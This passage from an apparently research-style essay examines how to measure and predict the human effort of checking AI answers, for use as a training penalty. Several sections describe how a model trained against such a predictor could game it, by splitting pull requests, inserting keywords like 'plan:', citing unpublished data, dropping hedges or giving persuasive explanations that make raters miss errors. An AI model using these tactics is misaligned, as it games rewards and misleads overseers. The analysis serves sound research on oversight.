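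Hans Krings (2001) distinguished temporal effort (time spent), technical effort (physical actions such as keystrokes) and cognitive effort (thought). He proposed that the time spent results from the other two combined. *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* (Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) points out that researchers can't simply add thought and physical action, because translators think while they type. Software can log time and keystrokes directly, but researchers have to infer thought from signs such as pauses. Lacruz and colleagues count the pauses per word and propose 300 milliseconds as the shortest pause to include, since routine typing often leaves gaps of up to 150 milliseconds or more between letters.

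The standard measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = fewest edits that turn the draft into the corrected version ÷ number of words

HTER counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts of words as edits. Five edits to a 50-word draft give an HTER of 0.1, which papers often write as 10. A translator who starts to rewrite a phrase, changes their mind and restores the draft scores zero, despite having typed and thought. Lacruz and colleagues therefore describe HTER as the effort a draft requires, which may differ from the effort a translator makes. They likewise distinguish the cognitive demand a text imposes from the cognitive effort a person exerts. The effort needed to check an output differs from a rater's observed effort in much the same way.

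Counting edits also leaves out the effort of understanding the text, which *Evaluating MT Systems* (2022) treats as separate from the effort of editing. This matters a great deal for raters, who have to check all of a correct answer even though it needs no edits. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), a study of grammar correction, found that deciding whether a sentence needed correcting at all was among the factors that most affected editing time.

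Total keystroke counts can also mislead by hiding changes in the kinds of keys pressed. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators used 1.33 keystrokes per character of the original when they translated from scratch and 0.54 when they corrected a draft, a fall of 59%. But navigation keys, which move the cursor, rose from 8% of keystrokes to 28%, or from about 0.11 to 0.15 per character.

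Some errors also take more thought to fix than others. Lacruz and colleagues give the example of "he drink the coffee", which an editor can usually fix without looking at the original. To fix "Helen Monica helps", the editor has to check the original to see who is helping whom. When five translation students corrected machine translations of Spanish talks, errors that required the original predicted their pauses better than errors that didn't. AI answers can contain both kinds of error. A rater can spot an arithmetic mistake from the answer alone, but has to look up a trial to find that its result was misreported.

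### Clock time

Clock time measures finding, reading, following and judging in one unit, and a rating tool can record it automatically. The developer still has to decide whose time to count.

In *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four undergraduates labelled 864 mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect in about 90 hours, or 6.25 minutes per proof. Two of them labelled each proof and a third settled disagreements, so one person's verdict took at most a little over three minutes on average. At 0.2 points per minute, a penalty for the whole procedure would take 1.25 points off an average proof, while a penalty for one verdict would take off about 0.6.

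The average may also be too low for proofs in general, because the 864 proofs were 48 attempts at each of 18 problems, and an annotator who had understood a problem could reuse that understanding on other attempts. The average also doesn't show how much checking times vary. Yang and colleagues' training data included refusals and empty proofs, which a person could reject in seconds, and a proof whose flaw came after some 1,500 words.

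Interruptions also make checking time hard to measure. Vadehra and colleagues used a survey tool to time eight professional editors as they made 17,367 corrections, then discarded the 334 (about 2%) that took more than 250 seconds. Without some limit, a sentence left on the screen during a phone call would look extremely hard. But a limit also removes sentences that took five minutes of real work. That matters little in grammar correction, but when raters check AI answers, the long checks are the ones the charge is meant to discourage, and a cut-off would delete them from the data. Stopping the clock when the rater stops typing wouldn't solve this, since a rater reading a trial report may not touch a key for minutes.

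Total time can also hide a shift from one kind of work to another. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built an AI tool for writing damage reports on medical devices and timed one expert on three reports with it and three without. Writing time fell by 50% and document research by 33%, while final review time doubled, so the reports took 30% less time overall. They don't say how long each part took, but these percentages would fit a 100-minute report with 60 minutes of writing, 30 of research and 10 of review. With the tool, those parts would take 30, 20 and 20 minutes, and review would rise from 10% of the time to 29%. A charge on total time would therefore favour the tool, while a charge on review time would penalise it. One expert and six reports are too few to establish the size of these changes.

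### Recordings that raters label themselves

Clock time shows when a rater finished but not what they were doing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) was an early study designed to record that activity, and it produced the labels that improved the acceptance predictor in the previous section. Each of its 21 programmers did one coding task of up to 20 minutes with Copilot, while software recorded the screen and logged each moment when a suggestion appeared or the programmer acted on it. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched the recording, split at those moments, and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. These included verifying a suggestion, writing new code, looking up documentation and "deferring thought for later", which meant accepting a suggestion with the intention of checking it afterwards. The labelling scheme is called CUPS (CodeRec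 User Programming States).

The programmers labelled 3,137 pieces. (The paper reports 1,096 suggestions in its introduction but 1,024 in its results section.) Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took about 14%.

The labels also revealed checking time that the logs alone would miss. When programmers verified a suggestion before accepting it, they accepted it an average of 3.96 seconds after seeing it. In 19% of these cases they went back to it afterwards, and counting that extra time raised the average to 7.03 seconds. When they had deferred the check, the same adjustment raised the average from 3.25 seconds to 15.21. A few very long checks pull that average up, but the median also rose, from 1.99 seconds to 6.48. Mozannar and colleagues say this kind of analysis nearly doubles the estimate of the time programmers spend dealing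 with a suggestion system.

A checking charge should include time spent checking after acceptance. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, against 18% of those they had verified beforehand. A charge based on time to acceptance would have been lower for the unchecked suggestions (3.25 seconds against 3.96), although they took about twice as long to check in the end. Raters have less reason to return to an answer after scoring it, but the people who use the answer will often check it later, and a rating tool doesn't record their time.

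Labelled recordings also have weaknesses. Each piece of a recording got a single label even if the programmer did two things in it, and the programmers couldn't label pieces that made up 6.5% of session time, mostly because the video was unclear. Each participant also spent about an hour on the study for an average of 12 minutes of coding. At that rate, a developer could realistically label only a small sample of ratings, perhaps to estimate the error in clock time, and would need an automatic estimate for the rest.

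### Counting the steps

A developer can also count the steps needed to check an answer, such as opening a source, finding a passage, comparing a figure or judging a method. The count depends on the answer, not on the rater's speed or care. A rater who skips a step spends less time, but the step still counts. In that respect, a step count reflects the effort needed to check an answer better than clock time does.

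Some steps are harder than others, however. Lacruz and colleagues describe and criticise an earlier "mental load" score from translation research, which ranked ten types of error by difficulty and used each type's rank as its weight. A passage with three wrong words (rank 3), two mistranslated idioms (rank 6) and one missing punctuation mark (rank 8) scored 3 × 3 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 8 = 29. The score correlated strongly with pauses. But the ranks only give the order of difficulty, and a rank-9 error is unlikely to be nine times as hard to fix as a rank-1 error. A plain count of errors also correlated well with pauses, probably because most of the errors were of the easier types.

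A better source of weights would be timing. If n_k is the number of steps of type k in an answer, and t_k is the time that careful raters typically need for such a step, then

checking cost = sum over step types of n_k × t_k.

Suppose opening a source takes half a minute, finding a passage takes two minutes and comparing it with the claim takes one. An answer with four claims, each citing a different paper, then takes 4 × 3.5 = 14 minutes to check. If the answer quotes each passage and the rater trusts the quotations, checking takes four minutes. If the rater also has to open each source and confirm the quotation with a text search, which might take half a minute, the total is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 8 minutes. These estimates depend on what the developer thinks a proper check includes. Some work, like following an argument, is also hard to divide into steps.

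### Asking raters how hard it was

The easiest way to measure a rater's effort is to ask them. Researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding, rushed and frustrating a task felt. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a five-question version in a preregistered study with 1,237 participants. Of these, 401 predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and 836 did the tasks, some alone and some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, now an old model). The 24 tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising an article, and all could be done in under five minutes.

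People predicted that AI would save them about 68 seconds per task. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took about 58 seconds longer than predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks but made no reliable difference to completion time overall. People still reported less effort with AI, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The correlation between time and reported effort was 0.26, so either one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other.

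One task shows how checking can cancel out the time AI saves. Participants had to build a logical argument with the same form as an example. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took about 111 seconds longer with it than without it. Dealing with the chatbot's reply took 114 seconds longer than writing the prompt, and Yu and colleagues found that replies to this task tended to be wordy and hard to understand.

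The study doesn't test raters directly. Its predictions were made in advance, while a rater would report on a check they had just finished, and its tasks involved producing answers as well as reading them. Still, it gives good reason not to use reported effort as a measure of time spent. If a developer charged for reported effort, a fluent answer that felt easy to read could be charged much less than another answer that took just as long to check properly.

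People do not always overestimate what AI saves, so a developer cannot correct for the error by assuming they do. O'Brien describes translators who believe they would work faster from scratch than by correcting a machine's draft, although studies have found that correcting can be faster. Yu's participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much of the machine, so the bias probably depends on a person's trade and how they feel about the tool.

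### What a minute of expertise costs

The most direct way to price expertise is to multiply the minutes a rater spends checking by the rater's wage, which can make a faster expert more expensive than a slower non-expert, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

Wages are a poor guide when only a few people are qualified to check an answer. The expert in Sigloch and Benzmüller's study is a publicly appointed and sworn expert witness under German law, whose assessments carry legal weight, so a lower-paid reader can't take his place. A developer could instead classify each answer by the least qualified person who can reach a well-founded verdict on it, and set a charge for each class that reflects how scarce those people are as well as what they earn.

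It is hard to work out how much expertise a rater needs. Yang and colleagues had undergraduates label proofs written by language models but used two professional Olympiad coaches to score proofs by students, so the kind of material doesn't determine the choice of rater by itself. In *Repairing Texts*, Krings and Koby challenge the idea that companies could save money by having people who can't read the original language correct machine translations. Such a person could fix "he drink the coffee" but not "Helen Monica helps". But *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites research in which larger pools of non-experts frequently produced accurate translations as quickly as experts. The developer would need to test each class of rater on answers whose correctness is already known.

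Such a test also gives a third way to price expertise, through the share of raters who can reach a verdict. Suppose a developer sends an answer to randomly chosen raters until one of them can judge it. If a share q of the raters can do so in t minutes, and the others give up after u minutes, the expected cost is

t + u × (1 − q) ÷ q.

Suppose a successful check takes 12 minutes (t), a failed one takes 4 (u), and a quarter of raters can judge the answer (q). On average there are three failed checks for each successful one, so the total time is 12 + 4 × 3 = 24 minutes, twice the time of the successful check. This estimate depends on raters admitting when they can't tell. Raters who guess make q look higher than it is, so an answer can seem quick to check because people are accepting or rejecting it without understanding it.

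### Differences between raters and their tools

Two people with the same instructions can put very different amounts of work into the same text. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and specialists in language technology corrected the same machine translations. The translators' average HTER was 8.0, and the technology specialists' was more than 10 points higher. The study suggests that the translators knew and followed the usual post-editing guidelines, while the specialists changed more than they had to. Programmers in the CUPS study spent an average of 22.4% of the session verifying, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, but some of that variation arose because they were working on different tasks.

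Raters may not agree on which problems are there to find. Vadehra and colleagues cite an experiment in which three people marked 200 sentences as correct or incorrect. The agreement scores for the three pairs were 0.4, 0.23 and 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement. If one rater sees a problem and another doesn't, their times measure different checks.

If only one rater checks each answer, the developer can't tell whether a check took long because the rater is slow or because the answer is laborious to check. Vadehra and colleagues gave three versions of each sentence to three different editors, so no editor had the advantage of having seen the sentence before, but each version still had only one editor's time. The developer can instead have several raters check some of the same answers and use those times to estimate each rater's speed. If a rater usually takes 1.5 times as long as colleagues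 on the shared answers, a 12-minute check by that rater counts as 8 minutes. *DivEMT* (2022) does something similar for languages, measuring seconds per word on the same source sentences in each one.

Paired comparisons in RLHF offer another way to control for differences between raters, because the same person checks both answers. But what the rater learns from checking the first answer makes the second quicker to check, so a developer would have to show half the raters one answer first and half the other.

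Tools also affect how much effort checking takes. O'Brien describes translation software that shows a machine's suggestion next to earlier translations, match scores, terminology and notes on who translated what and when. All of it might be useful, but translators have to process it while deciding what to correct, which can overload them. A rater with a search box that jumps to the cited passage may need one minute for a check that takes five with a 40-page PDF. If the developer improves the tool halfway through training, the recorded effort falls even though the model's answers haven't changed. *Evaluating MT Systems* proposes counting additions, deletions and replacements instead of key presses, because the number of key presses depends on the software. Counting checking steps has the same advantage, as long as the tool doesn't start doing some of the steps itself.

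A fixed time limit gives every rater the same time for every answer, so answers that are harder to check lead to more mistakes instead of longer checking times. In one experiment on training models to write answers that are easy to check, people had 45 seconds.

Whatever the measure, the developer also has to know whether the rater really checked. Yu and colleagues excluded wrong and careless answers before comparing times, which removed 6.3% of the responses from people working alone and 4.0% from those using AI. A developer could similarly mix in answers with known errors and use only the times of raters who caught them. Raters would also have to point to the error, since a guess between "right" and "wrong" succeeds half the time.

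### One pair of answers, several costs

Suppose two answers to a question about a drug's side effects are equally good. Answer A quotes the statistical result that answers the question, but only a pharmacologist can interpret it. She needs four minutes and three steps: reading the result, working through the statistics and judging the answer. Answer B cites a plain-language guideline without quoting it. A lay rater needs ten minutes and four steps: opening the guideline, finding the passage, reading it and judging the answer. The pharmacologist could check B in five minutes. She earns $120 an hour and the lay rater earns $24.

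In this example, the charge is 0.2 points per minute, 0.5 points per step or 0.5 points per dollar. These rates make the charge for a lay rater's minute the same whether it is based on time or money. In the mixed pool, one rater in five is a pharmacologist, and lay raters give up on answer A after three minutes.

| What the developer counts | Charge on A | Charge on B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, each answer going to the least qualified rater able to judge it | 0.8 | 2.0 |
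| Steps | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Wages, each answer going to the least qualified rater able to judge it | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Wages, with the pharmacologist checking both | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Minutes, with raters drawn at random from the mixed pool | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Answer A has the lower charge in three rows and answer B in two. If the points are on the reward model's scale and β is 1, charging for minutes in the first row multiplies the odds of A against B by about 3.3. Charging for wages in the third row multiplies the odds of B against A by about 7.4, even though the answers are the same. A developer with plenty of money but few hours of rater time would have reason to charge for minutes, while one who pays specialists by the hour would probably prefer to charge for wages. In this case, charging for minutes to save money would train the model to write answers that need the most expensive rater to check them.

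## Can checking cost be predicted well enough to train on?

A developer can time a sample of checks, but training produces far more answers than people could time. A run as long as Lee and colleagues' would produce about 1.2 million answers if each step covered 64 questions. The fifty raters from the earlier example would need 341 working days to check them at five minutes each. The developer therefore needs a predictor, a model that estimates the checking cost of every answer from signals that are easier to collect, much as a reward model estimates the score.

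Any predictor makes errors, and the errors enter the reward along with the cost:

reward = score − λ × (checking cost + prediction error)

Random errors in the predictor do fairly little harm, because the language model can't learn to produce them. Errors tied to a feature of the text are worse. At a penalty of 0.2 points per minute, a phrase that lowers the estimated checking time by five minutes raises the reward by a full point, whether or not it saves the rater any time. By Shapira and colleagues' theorem, training will make that phrase more common. A usable predictor has to be accurate on existing answers and stay accurate once a model is rewarded for lowering the predictor's estimates.

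### Length and readability

Length is easy to compute and gives some information about checking effort. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people chose between competing explanations, and the length of an item correlated with their response time at 0.669, accounting for about 45% of the variation. But that correlation is across different problems, whereas a charge depends on differences between answers to the same question. A model can lower a length-based estimate by deleting its quotations, which leaves the rater to find the passages.

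Readability scores estimate how hard a text is to read, usually from the length of its words and sentences. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested 20 of them against the eye movements of 638 adults. The adults read paragraphs from 30 newspaper articles, each in either its original version or one simplified by language teachers. The researchers tested whether the change in a method's score between versions predicted the change in reading ease. Because both versions had the same content, the test resembles a comparison between two answers to one question.

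Most methods did poorly, including the classic formulas, two commercial products and six language models from 2024 and 2025. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Most methods also did better when the researchers compared different texts without controlling for content, so part of their apparent accuracy came from differences in topic difficulty. Simple properties of words did better, especially surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3.

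A language model could lower its average surprisal by writing "many patients" instead of "17.3% of patients". The sentence would read more smoothly, but the rater would have a vaguer claim to check. This kind of feedback is already possible, since *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) used predicted reading times to steer what a model wrote.

Even a perfect predictor of reading ease would capture only a small part of the effort of checking an answer. Simplification cut the time spent on each word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. Over a 300-word answer, that saves about 4 and 10 seconds, not counting the time saved by any words the simplifier removed. The check in the earlier example takes twelve minutes because the rater has to search three papers.

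### Review effort on pull requests

Software projects record the discussion on each pull request, which gives researchers a large supply of data on review effort. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents in 2,807 projects. They added up the reviews and comments on each one, labelled the top fifth as high-effort, and trained a decision-tree model to identify those at submission. The model's inputs included the number of added and deleted lines, the number and types of files, and the length of the description.

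Dao and colleagues trained a model on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones. It ranked a high-effort pull request above one that was not high-effort 96% of the time. Reviewing only the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. On projects absent from the training data, the 96% fell to 83%. A predictor that used size alone dropped much more, from 93% to 65%. A language model that read only the description scored 52% on unseen projects, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

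Setting a charge requires estimating an amount, which is harder than picking out the top fifth. The model in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used features available at submission and explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time until merging. The second figure is close to the 13% that Mozannar and colleagues reached for verification time. Time until merging is an imprecise measure of work because it also depends on the length of the reviewers' queue and the project's release schedule.

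The comment count has a different weakness because it misses reading that leaves no comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of AI-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded review by a human. People may have read some of the others carefully without writing anything. A predictor trained on comment counts would assign zero effort both to an hour of reading without comment and to an approval given without reading.

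An agent can easily lower its predicted checking effort without making its work easier to check. It can split one change into five small pull requests, each with a low estimate, but reviewers still have to read every line and then work out how the pieces fit together. Dao and colleagues' model also uses a flag for whether the description contains a plan, which a text search sets when it finds words such as "plan:" or "steps:". Agents that stated a plan were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback. If the flag lowers the predicted effort, an agent trained against the predictor could get a lower estimate just by adding one of those words.

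Size also predicts little about what happens once the review conversation starts. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Conversations averaged 1.76 comments when people reviewed code written by other people, and 11.8% more, or about 1.97, when they reviewed code written by an AI agent. The extra comments include the agent's own replies, but the human reviewer has to read and answer them. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but when the reviewer later asked where the pull request was, it replied that it couldn't create one.

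The extra discussion didn't bring more fixes. The code changed in response to 47.6% of the conversations about human-written code without any further exchange with an AI agent, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. The comparison doesn't control for the type or size of the change, so the 11.8% may partly reflect what people give agents to do. It also includes only 6,519 conversations in which humans reviewed AI-written code. AI reviewers create reading work too. Developers adopted 16.6% of their code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers, leaving five out of six AI suggestions to be read and rejected, or ignored.

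Reviewers attribute much of their effort to things a line count doesn't measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who said their effort depended on whether an AI-written pull request had a limited scope, a rationale tied to the project, validation beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and own the code afterwards. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these are missing. Even a correct change can leave reviewers with a lot of this work. The responses are self-reports rather than timings, but they suggest that a predictor needs to consider the support that comes with an answer as well as its size.

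### What an AI fact-checker spends

A more direct approach is to have an AI agent do the check and add up the cost. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for misinformation in *VEX-Bench*. They had seven language models write 5,880 false or misleading articles on 60 topics, using seven methods to get the models to comply, and gave the valid articles to a fact-checking agent with web search. They priced each search at 2.5 cents and estimated the cost of the agent's text from the length of its transcripts.

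On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. Search made up 11.46 cents of the checking cost, or between four and five searches per article. The ratio was highest for Grok-4.1-Fast, whose articles cost 0.13 cents to write and 21.6 cents to check, or 169 times as much, mostly because they were so cheap to write. Writing costs varied 33-fold across the seven models, while average checking costs ranged only from 15.5 to 21.6 cents.

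Such an agent is affordable as a stand-in for raters. Checking 1.2 million answers at this price would cost about $220,000, less than a tenth of what lay raters at $24 an hour would earn for five-minute checks. But the agent's cost doesn't directly measure human effort. At the same wage, 17.86 cents pays for 27 seconds of a rater's time. Nobody timed people checking these articles, so we can't tell whether a 20-cent article takes a person longer to check than a 10-cent one.

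*VEX-Bench* also contains a second estimate of verification cost, made by a language model that rated every article from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that a reader could debunk the article within a minute, and a 5 meant that several claims needed an expert. Huang and colleagues tuned the rating prompt to match two people who scored 100 articles from the text alone. Articles with higher ratings had a larger share of claims for which the agent found insufficient evidence, so the rating carries some information about how hard an article is to check.

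The ratings still don't match the agent's spending on which articles are costly to check. One method, which uses evidence-based persuasion to get the model to comply, produced the articles with the highest rated verification cost, but the agent spent 17.4 cents on each, slightly less than average. The articles that cost the agent most, at 23 cents, had middling ratings. One likely reason is that the agent could search only public information, so it may have stopped early, without a verdict, on claims that needed an expert or restricted data. If so, the agent would spend least on some of the claims that would take a person longest to settle.

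A model trained against the bill could exploit this by attributing a claim to unpublished data. The agent would give up sooner, which would lower the bill, but the rater would have no way to check the claim. A model trained against the rating could name a familiar public body as the source of each claim, which would make an article look easy to check even if that body never published the figure.

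### Thinking tokens as a measure of human thought

Reasoning models write more tokens on harder problems, so people have asked whether token counts track the time a person would need. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compared token counts from two open models with existing records of how long people took on six kinds of reasoning problem, from arithmetic to judgements about causes. Within one kind of problem, the correlation between tokens and response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the averages for the six kinds, it was about 0.89, in line with the 0.97 that de Varda and colleagues had found for another model on seven kinds.

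The within-task correlations matter more for a charge, and they vary a lot. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in human times, and one of 0.91 for 83%. Some of the relationship might come from longer problems taking longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* removed the effect of length from both the human and model measures, and a clear correlation remained for the larger of Hu and Wang's two models.

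The link with human times depends on how the model was trained. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. A developer who makes a smaller copy of an estimator would have to test it against people again.

All these experiments measured how long people took to solve problems, and checking someone else's solution is a different task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) is somewhat closer to checking because it compared people and models on content moderation, where both judge a given text. It also warns that a correlation doesn't show that people and models reason alike. People and models may diverge on the hardest items, as the title of *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests.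 A rater who gives up on a hard answer after two minutes is recorded as taking only two minutes, while a model may keep generating tokens.

How a model would lower the estimate depends on whose tokens the developer counts. If they are the writer's own, the model shortens its hidden working, as the length experiments have shown, and the answer that reaches the rater may be no easier to check. If they are a checker's, the model could leave out the intermediate steps that the checker would otherwise examine.

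Asking a language model how long the job takes requires even fewer resources. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts how long people need for a task, uses this method as one of its baselines. The prompt contains a description of the task and several reference tasks, and asks for a single estimate in minutes. A developer could write the same kind of prompt for checks, but a statement in the answer that anyone can confirm it quickly might then lower the charge.

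### Simulated readers with limited effort

Real readers don't check everything, and a simulation can include that. In Zerhoudi (2026), in *PA-User*, each simulated reader has an effort budget between 0 and 1. For every search result, the reader accepts it, discards it or verifies it, depending on how much they trust that kind of source, how much is at stake and how much budget remains. Verifying uses up

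c₀ + c₁ × difficulty

of the budget, which partly recovers between sessions. A reader who wants to verify a result but has too little budget left accepts it.

Zerhoudi ran 200 of these readers on a collection of 85,449 answers written by people and by ChatGPT. They verified 34.5% of the results, compared with 70.2% when their effort was unlimited. In medicine and finance, false results that they accepted made up 12.2% of all results, compared with 17.1% for readers who accepted everything and 5.1% for readers with unlimited effort. In this model, readers are also less likely to check the answers that follow one that takes a lot of effort, and charging for each answer separately would not account for this.

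The simulation is a weak predictor of checking effort, though. Its difficulty number comes from average sentence length, the variety of words and the number of hedges such as "may". Researchers use these features to tell AI-written text from human text, but the features don't measure how long it takes to check a claim. Zerhoudi took the other settings from surveys and earlier studies and did not fit the simulated readers' behaviour to real users. A model could change the estimate without changing the evidence by rewording its sentences or dropping its hedges, and dropping a hedge would also make a doubtful claim look certain.

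### Testing a predictor before and after training

One day of work by the fifty raters would be enough for a first test. They could check four answers to each of 300 questions, and check each answer three times, for a total of 3,600 checks at five minutes each. The answers should include planted errors, so that the developer can identify raters who weren't really checking and discard their times.

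The developer then has to keep some raters and topics out of the predictor's training data, because Dao and colleagues' size-only predictor seemed to do very well until it was tested on unfamiliar projects. With 30 topics, the developer might hold out ten raters and six topics. The predictor trains on the other forty raters' checks on the other 24 topics, which is 64% of the data. The test uses only the held-out raters' checks on the held-out topics, which is 4% of the data, or about 144 checks. The remaining 32% share either a rater or a topic with the training data, so they belong in neither set. Repeating the procedure with different raters and topics held out makes up for the small test set.

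The measure of success should follow Gruteke Klein and colleagues and compare differences:

correlation between (predicted cost of A − predicted cost of B) and (measured time for A − measured time for B),

where A and B are answers to the same question. Different raters should time A and B. A predictor worth using has to beat length alone on this measure. It can't be expected to do better than one group of raters' times do at predicting another's.

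Before any training, the developer can also test easy edits that might lower the estimated checking time. Raters time how long they take to check an answer with its quotations deleted, a change split into five pull requests, or a claim attributed to unpublished data, and the developer compares these times with the estimates. If an edit lowers the estimate but leaves the actual time unchanged, a model will probably learn to make the same edit.

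This still doesn't cover edits that nobody thought of. Dao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Zerhoudi all tested their estimates on text from models that had not been trained against those estimates. The decisive test is to have new raters time, after training, how long it takes to check answers from the starting model and the trained one, without knowing which is which. They should also time answers from a control model trained for just as long with λ set to zero, because training for correctness alone can also shorten answers, as Lee and colleagues found.

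If the predictor estimates an average checking time of 8 minutes for the control model and 4 for the trained one, but raters take 8 minutes and 7, the actual saving is only a quarter of the predicted one. At a penalty of 0.2 points per minute, the trained model gains 0.8 points for a saving worth 0.2. The developer should also compare how many wrong answers the raters approved from each model, since a check can become shorter because the rater missed something.

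This test is small compared with the training run. If the time for a single check has a standard deviation of 6 minutes, 200 checks per model give a standard error of 0.6 minutes on the difference between two averages, which is usually enough to detect a real saving of about two minutes. The 600 checks would take the fifty raters about a quarter of a day. The developer can add the new times to the predictor's data, refit it and train again, but the next model will be optimised against a predictor with different errors, so the checks need to be timed again in each round.

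## Which forms of support are quicker to check without more errors slipping through?

A model charged for checking effort learns to offer whatever support raters get through fastest. Support can be fast because it saves raters a search or because it persuades them to stop looking. Timing alone can't distinguish these cases, so a fair comparison also has to measure the share of wrong answers that people catch. Several experiments have timed people with different kinds of support, but not all of them counted the errors that people missed.

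### Passages and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 adults in the United States, recruited through an online platform, to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five entries, such as where the reported study took place and what it found, so each person judged 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

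On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The AI's own answers were all correct, so the researchers prompted it for plausible wrong ones and edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. One article reported that feeding predators had cut their raids on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer reported a 35% rise in breeding success.

The participants worked in three groups of 54. One group could open the full article and search it. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula picked as the closest word matches to the answer. The third saw a short explanation by a language model that had read the article and been told to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in.

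Counting only correct judgments, people took an average of 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article, 33.0 with the passages and 25.4 with the explanations. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. On these figures, the explanations appear to offer the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The acceptance rates tell against that. Since 70% of the answers were right, a perfect checker would have accepted 70%. People accepted 71.5% with the full article, 64.7% with passages and 86.5% with explanations. Irons and colleagues report that the explanation group did much worse than the others on the wrong answers, and their averages allow a rough estimate of how much worse, because

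accuracy − acceptance = share of answers that are wrong × (2 × share of wrong answers caught − 1).

When 30% of the answers were wrong, people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with passages and 41% with explanations. The explanation group made up the difference in overall accuracy by rejecting only about 2% of the right answers, compared with 9% for the full article and 16% for passages.

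Suppose a rater checks 100 such answers, 30 of them wrong. With passages, the rater takes about 55 minutes and accepts six wrong answers. With explanations, the rater takes about 42 minutes but accepts 18 wrong answers, roughly one more for every minute saved.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 84% with passages and 95% with explanations, even though the explanation group would still have approved three in five of the wrong answers.

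A charge on time alone therefore favors explanations over passages, although explanations raise the chance of a false acceptance by about 12 percentage points. At 0.2 points per minute, the 7.6 seconds an explanation saves are worth 0.025 points per answer. Subtracting more than about 0.2 points for each false acceptance would make passages the better choice. If wrongly rejecting a right answer carried the same penalty, the penalty would have to be about 1.1 points, because passages led people to reject more right answers. The developer can apply either penalty only to answers whose correctness is already known, such as the planted errors in a timing test.

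The participants don't seem to have noticed that the explanations were hiding errors. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. People found the task about equally demanding with passages and explanations, and more demanding with the full article. The explanation group trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with passages), although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their passages or articles. A developer who asked raters which support worked best would probably not learn about the hidden errors.

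Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information for people usually help, while machines that also recommend a decision make people worse at catching mistakes. Unlike the passages, the explanations gave readers a verdict. The instruction to justify the answer may have made the problem worse, and they suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against the answer.

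For short facts, such as the location of a study, the kind of support made no reliable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, accuracy was higher with the full article than with explanations. It also seemed higher than with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People accepted fewer of these longer answers with passages than with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain everything a summary drew on. The researchers added this analysis after the main one, so it needs confirming.

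The participants were members of the public reading popular articles. The researchers discarded an article's results when the person had hardly opened the support, so the times describe people who looked at it. Raters and users may often not look at it. In a pilot with only six people, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) found that participants opened the citation for 30% of answers, or for 70% when the answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

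### Links to data and passages selected in advance

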